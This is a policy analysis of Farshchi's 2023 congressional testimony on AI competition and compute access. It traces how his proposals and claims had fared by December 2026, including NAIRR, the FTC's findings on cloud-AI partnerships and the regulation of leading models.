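Chowdhury's best-known line that morning was "Brakes help you drive faster". She meant that people feel comfortable driving fast because they know they can stop, and that companies likewise need safeguards before they will use AI. She told Foushee that, among the large companies she had advised, 99 percent of those that decided against an AI system did so because they could not reliably trust or predict its results. She based that figure on her own experience, not a survey. Farshchi similarly said that unclear rules left companies unsure what training data they could use.

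They also agreed on the need for transparency, but Chowdhury had a more detailed plan. Chowdhury (2023), in *Submitted Written Testimony for Full Committee Hearing*, proposed giving independent researchers access to models and data through technology that protects privacy. She wanted funding for outside audits and legal protection for "ethical hackers", who look for flaws so they can be fixed. She also proposed an Office of Responsible Use of Technology to assist existing regulators, and a global body for problems too big for one country.

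Delangue (2023), in *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue*, came closest to Farshchi's position on competition. He wrote that a few well-funded organizations dominated AI, and he was the only other witness to endorse NAIRR. He wanted support for start-ups "conducting public interest research", a condition Farshchi had not set. Farshchi praised open source without mentioning misuse, but Delangue acknowledged that fully open systems can attract malicious users and wrote that Hugging Face let researchers control who could use sensitive systems.

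Murdick wrote that Congress might need to expand existing agencies' powers or create a new, semi-independent agency. The new agency would check how other agencies used and oversaw AI, direct problems to the right place and cover any gaps. He wanted Congress to answer several questions first, including how to avoid regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. That question is directly relevant to Farshchi's concern about dominant companies, but Farshchi took no position on a new agency.

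Murdick also warned against letting fear of China deter oversight, writing that "China isn't 10 feet tall". Farshchi had used competition with China to argue for more spending, but never against regulation.

### What members left alone

No member questioned Farshchi's comparison with Standard Oil, his claim that Google and Microsoft attached conditions to their investments, or Lux's stakes in the companies he praised. Stevens mentioned Lux's $5 billion, but only to say that the firm would be deciding where to invest while the government acted as a good steward. Each member had about five minutes, so the lack of a challenge does not show whether they agreed with him.

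His broader concern had some support. Lofgren had taken it as given that three companies held the necessary compute, and Suzanne Bonamici, an Oregon Democrat, listed "market dominance by large firms" among her worries about AI. She was also the only member to name NAIRR during questioning, when she asked Chowdhury whether it might have a role in defining ethical AI. Nobody asked Farshchi how much Congress should spend on NAIRR.

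### Coverage and written answers

VentureBeat's report on the hearing, published the same day, led with Delangue's defense of open source and named Farshchi only in the list of other witnesses. Open source was already in the news because two weeks earlier senators had written to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak and possible misuse of the company's language model LLaMA. *The Open-Source AI Imperative* (Combessie, 2023), a blog post written for the AI testing company Giskard a week after the hearing, also focused on Delangue.

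Hendrix's unofficial transcript made Farshchi's spoken statement easy to find online. The transcript has the wrong date, which also appears on Chowdhury's written statement and may have originated there. Lux's newsletter *Never Again* covered Josh Wolfe's testimony to the House China Select Committee.

Farshchi also answered written questions after the hearing, and his replies are on pages 97 to 99 of the printed record.

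## What happened to his proposals and claims by December 2026

By September 2026, the NSF was turning NAIRR into a permanent program, but Congress had not passed the law Farshchi had asked for. The program was helping hundreds of research teams, but its budget was far too small to train a leading model.

### NAIRR began as a pilot

The NSF launched a pilot version of NAIRR in January 2024, seven months after the hearing. According to the engineering society ASME's *Senate Reintroduces Bipartisan CREATE AI Act to Codify National AI Research Resource*, the NSF was following an executive order from President Joe Biden, so it did not need a new law.

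NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* lists 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors as partners, and reports that the pilot had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students. By September 2026, NSF said the pilot had supported over 800 research projects.

One team used the pilot's computers to train a model on more than 134 million pairs of images and descriptions so that it could identify farm pests and plant diseases. Researchers at Cornell tested how well AI systems could untie simulated knots and found that they did worse as the knots became more complex. The NAIRR task force had these kinds of experiments in mind.

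It is less clear how much start-ups use the program. The NSF lists them among the program's intended users, but the five projects it highlighted after two years all came from universities or university-led institutes. The NSF did not count companies separately from universities when it reported the number of teams.

The private partners include NVIDIA, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (2026). Their contributions supplement the public funding but make NAIRR depend partly on companies whose dominance Farshchi wanted the government to reduce.

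The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but the Trump administration kept it going. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan called for "a lean and sustainable NAIRR operations capability". In September 2026, the NSF announced an operations center, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The center will run the NAIRR portal, coordinate the organizations that supply computing, and train users.

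The NSF offered at most $35 million over up to five years for this work and will pay for it from its ordinary budget, FedScoop reported. That is $7 million a year if the full amount is spent evenly over five years. The task force had wanted eight or nine times that for the operating organization. The $35 million excludes the computing time that partners provide, so it understates NAIRR's total value.

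### The bill to make it permanent

In 2023, House members first proposed the CREATE AI Act, which would establish NAIRR in law. It failed in that Congress, according to NYU Tandon's *NAIRR 'Essential' to maintain US leadership in AI, experts say*. In December 2024, a bipartisan House task force recommended passing such a law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu, who had questioned Farshchi about OpenAI's profits, led the task force. Obernolte described the recommendation in Tech Policy Press' *OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan*.

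Obernolte and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, reintroduced the bill in March 2025. Their new version invited private companies to help pay for NAIRR, according to Nextgov/FCW's *New bill would codify an AI resource piloted under Biden* (2025). Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced their own version on April 29, 2026, according to the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (2026).

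The House Science Committee approved the House bill 29–0 on June 25, 2026. It added an amendment from Valerie Foushee to ensure that NAIRR's resources work together. Foushee had asked Farshchi about access for smaller companies. In early September, LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) still listed the committee vote as the bill's latest action. The Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren said she wanted the House to take up the committee's AI bills before the end of this Congress. This Congress ends in early January 2027, after which sponsors would have to reintroduce any unfinished bill.

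Even if the bill passes, Congress will have to provide the money separately. In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress authorized $18.9 billion for the NSF in fiscal year 2027. The Trump administration requested about $4 billion, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). Congress can give more, and it gave the agency $8.75 billion for 2026.

The task force had already proposed the plan to Congress when Farshchi endorsed it, so the bill's progress is not evidence that his testimony had any influence.

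### NAIRR and the cost of a leading model

The cost of training has probably moved further out of NAIRR's reach since 2023. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024) that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If Farshchi's $100 million figure had grown at that rate, a leading model would cost about $1.4 billion to train in 2026. This projection is rough because the leading companies seldom publish their costs.

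The NSF's entire AI budget would not cover such a run. In its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), the NSF asked for $655 million for AI, about a third less than the $965 million in its 2025 plan. That money also has to pay for research grants, education and data.

The government faces the same choice on a smaller scale. If it divided $100 million equally among NAIRR's 800 projects, each would get $125,000, which could pay for a useful experiment. Spending it all on one large model would leave nothing for the other 799 projects.

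### His other funding proposals

Farshchi had also asked for larger grants to the best researchers. Under the 2027 request, the NSF expects to fund 7 percent of proposals, down from 18 percent. Its money would go to fewer people, but mainly because it would have much less to give.

NSF's planned Tech Labs program is closer to his idea. It would pay full-time teams to work on difficult technologies, give them considerable independence, and release money as they reach agreed milestones.

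The NSF has also made one large award for open AI, giving $75 million to a project led by the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, to build fully open models for scientific research. NVIDIA provided another $77 million. The $152 million total is in the price range Farshchi gave for a single leading model in 2023. The project combines concentrated funding with openness, two aims he had struggled to reconcile, but its models are for scientists, not for start-ups trying to overtake OpenAI.

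His third proposal on competition, open government data, has made some progress. The NSF selected ten datasets for the NAIRR pilot, and Congress gave the Department of Energy $150 million in 2025 to prepare scientific data for AI.

The Department of Energy's data funding supports the Genesis Mission, which President Donald Trump launched in November 2025. The department is to connect its supercomputers, laboratories, AI systems and data on one platform for researchers. The administration's 2027 budget request includes $1.2 billion for seven AI supercomputers at two national laboratories, according to the newsletter *President Releases FY 27 Budget Request*. If Congress pays for them, they will come closer than NAIRR to the specialized facility that Farshchi described to Lofgren. However, the mission's goals are science, energy and national security, not helping new companies compete with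 Google.

### What the Federal Trade Commission found

In 2023, outsiders could not check Farshchi's accusation that start-ups funded by Google or Microsoft had to spend the money "solely" on the investor's compute. In January 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, began a study using its power to demand information from companies.

FTC staff published their findings a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). They examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. The three cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in total, according to the FTC, and also developed their own AI.

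FTC staff found that the AI developers had to spend a large part of each investment on the investor's cloud services, according to *FTC flags potential antitrust risks in Big Tech AI partnerships*. Staff called this "circular spending" and said it was one way for a cloud company to reduce its potential losses on the investment.

A cloud company might invest $1 billion in a start-up that must spend $700 million of it on the company's cloud services. If those services cost $400 million to provide, the company makes a $300 million profit on them, so it loses only $700 million if the start-up fails. A venture capital firm such as Lux has no cloud services to sell and would lose the full $1 billion. Cloud companies can therefore afford to offer start-ups better terms than Lux can, which gave Farshchi another reason to dislike these deals.

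The findings support the main part of his accusation, but not the word "solely" as a general description, because "a large part" is less than all of the money. The FTC said in its press release that the cloud companies had also gained certain exclusivity rights, so some contracts may have been stricter than others. Staff studied only two AI developers, both among the most prominent in the industry, so the findings cannot show what terms smaller start-ups accepted.

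FTC staff warned in their report that the partnerships might make it harder for other developers to get computing power and skilled engineers, but did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, partly disagreed with the report (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). Trump made Ferguson chairman three days later. By August 2025, the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke considered the report's significance uncertain under the new administration (*Cloud and Competition Policy*, 2025).

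### Who sells computing power

The largest AI developers have since spread their orders across more suppliers. In 2025, OpenAI signed contracts with Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave, a newer cloud company that specializes in renting out NVIDIA chips. That October, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing orders, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft cloud services.

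The link between investment and spending has also continued. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and NVIDIA up to $10 billion. Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, six times Microsoft's maximum investment.

By December 2026, Farshchi's list of three suppliers was too short, although all three remained very large. He had asked for federal incentives to bring in new suppliers, but enormous orders from private customers brought in Oracle and CoreWeave. A small start-up may have more companies to rent from than in 2023, but it has to compete for chips with customers that have promised to spend tens of billions of dollars.

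### MosaicML and Hugging Face

Databricks announced its purchase of MosaicML on June 26, 2023, four days after the hearing. The $1.3 billion price included payments to keep employees from leaving. In *Databricks says it's buying MosaicML in a bid to 'democratize A.I.'*, Beltran (2023) described it as a stock deal, in which Databricks paid with its own shares. Companies rarely negotiate a purchase of that size in four days, so talks had probably started before the hearing. This does not show that Farshchi knew of them.

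The sale makes MosaicML a weaker example of an independent challenger. But the buyer, Databricks, was not Microsoft, Google or Amazon, and it kept building open models. In March 2024, it released DBRX, an open-weight model that it said outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3.5. OpenAI had by then been selling the more capable GPT-4 for a year, so the team had, as in 2023, caught up with an earlier OpenAI model but not the newest one. Databricks also runs its service on the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so its growth brings those companies business.

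Hugging Face has grown without trying to train the most powerful models. By July 2026, it had passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its continuing subscriptions and contracts), according to *Hugging Face's CEO on Open Source AI* (Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), a podcast from the venture capital firm a16z. Delangue was still chief executive and still arguing for competition over consolidation. His company shows that a start-up can build a substantial business by helping others share and use models. That is easier than paying to train a leading model, which could cost many times Hugging Face's annual revenue.

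The other companies that Farshchi named never competed directly with OpenAI, so their success or failure would be weak evidence of whether a new company could afford to train a leading general-purpose model.

### Open models and competition with China

In 2023, Farshchi argued that wider access and more competition would keep the United States ahead of China. American companies still had the strongest models overall in December 2026, but Chinese companies had the best open-weight ones. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, first among open-weight models on December 3.

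The gap between open and closed models had also narrowed considerably. In July, the programmer Willison (2026) said that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had shown open-weight models could stand "toe-to-toe" with the leading closed ones. He also noted that almost every big name in AI had signed public letters on open models and American leadership.

Moonshot's success supports Farshchi's belief that companies other than OpenAI and the American cloud giants could build excellent models. It also shows that openness does not by itself keep the United States ahead. The leading American companies kept their best models closed and stayed ahead, while Chinese companies released theirs and came close. This counts against Delangue's 2023 claim that growing secrecy was eroding the American lead, although nobody can know how large that lead would have been if American companies had been more open.

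An American start-up can download Kimi, a Chinese open model, and build a product on it without paying to train its own. Chinese open models can therefore increase competition in the American market, which Farshchi wanted, but also make American companies more dependent on Chinese technology, which he presumably would not have wanted.

Supporters of NAIRR have continued to argue that the United States needs it to compete with China. In 2025, the House held a hearing on DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose inexpensive open-weight model had surprised many American observers. Tech Policy Press' *House Hearing on DeepSeek* lists Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, as a witness. She said that without NAIRR, "We simply cannot compete against China". This was too strong a claim about leading models, since American companies stayed ahead while NAIRR was still a small pilot.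 It is more plausible for university research, where China publishes more and American researchers often lack computing power.

### Regulation since the hearing

The federal government now intervenes in the release of leading models, something Farshchi neither proposed nor opposed in 2023. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

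Congress has moved more slowly. In June, House members from both parties proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). In September, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI, but *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reported that no vote was expected soon.

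Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals that were pending in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. One, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. This requirement resembles the aviation rules that Farshchi had used as a template for regulating driverless vehicles, but he had wanted regulators to wait until that technology matured.
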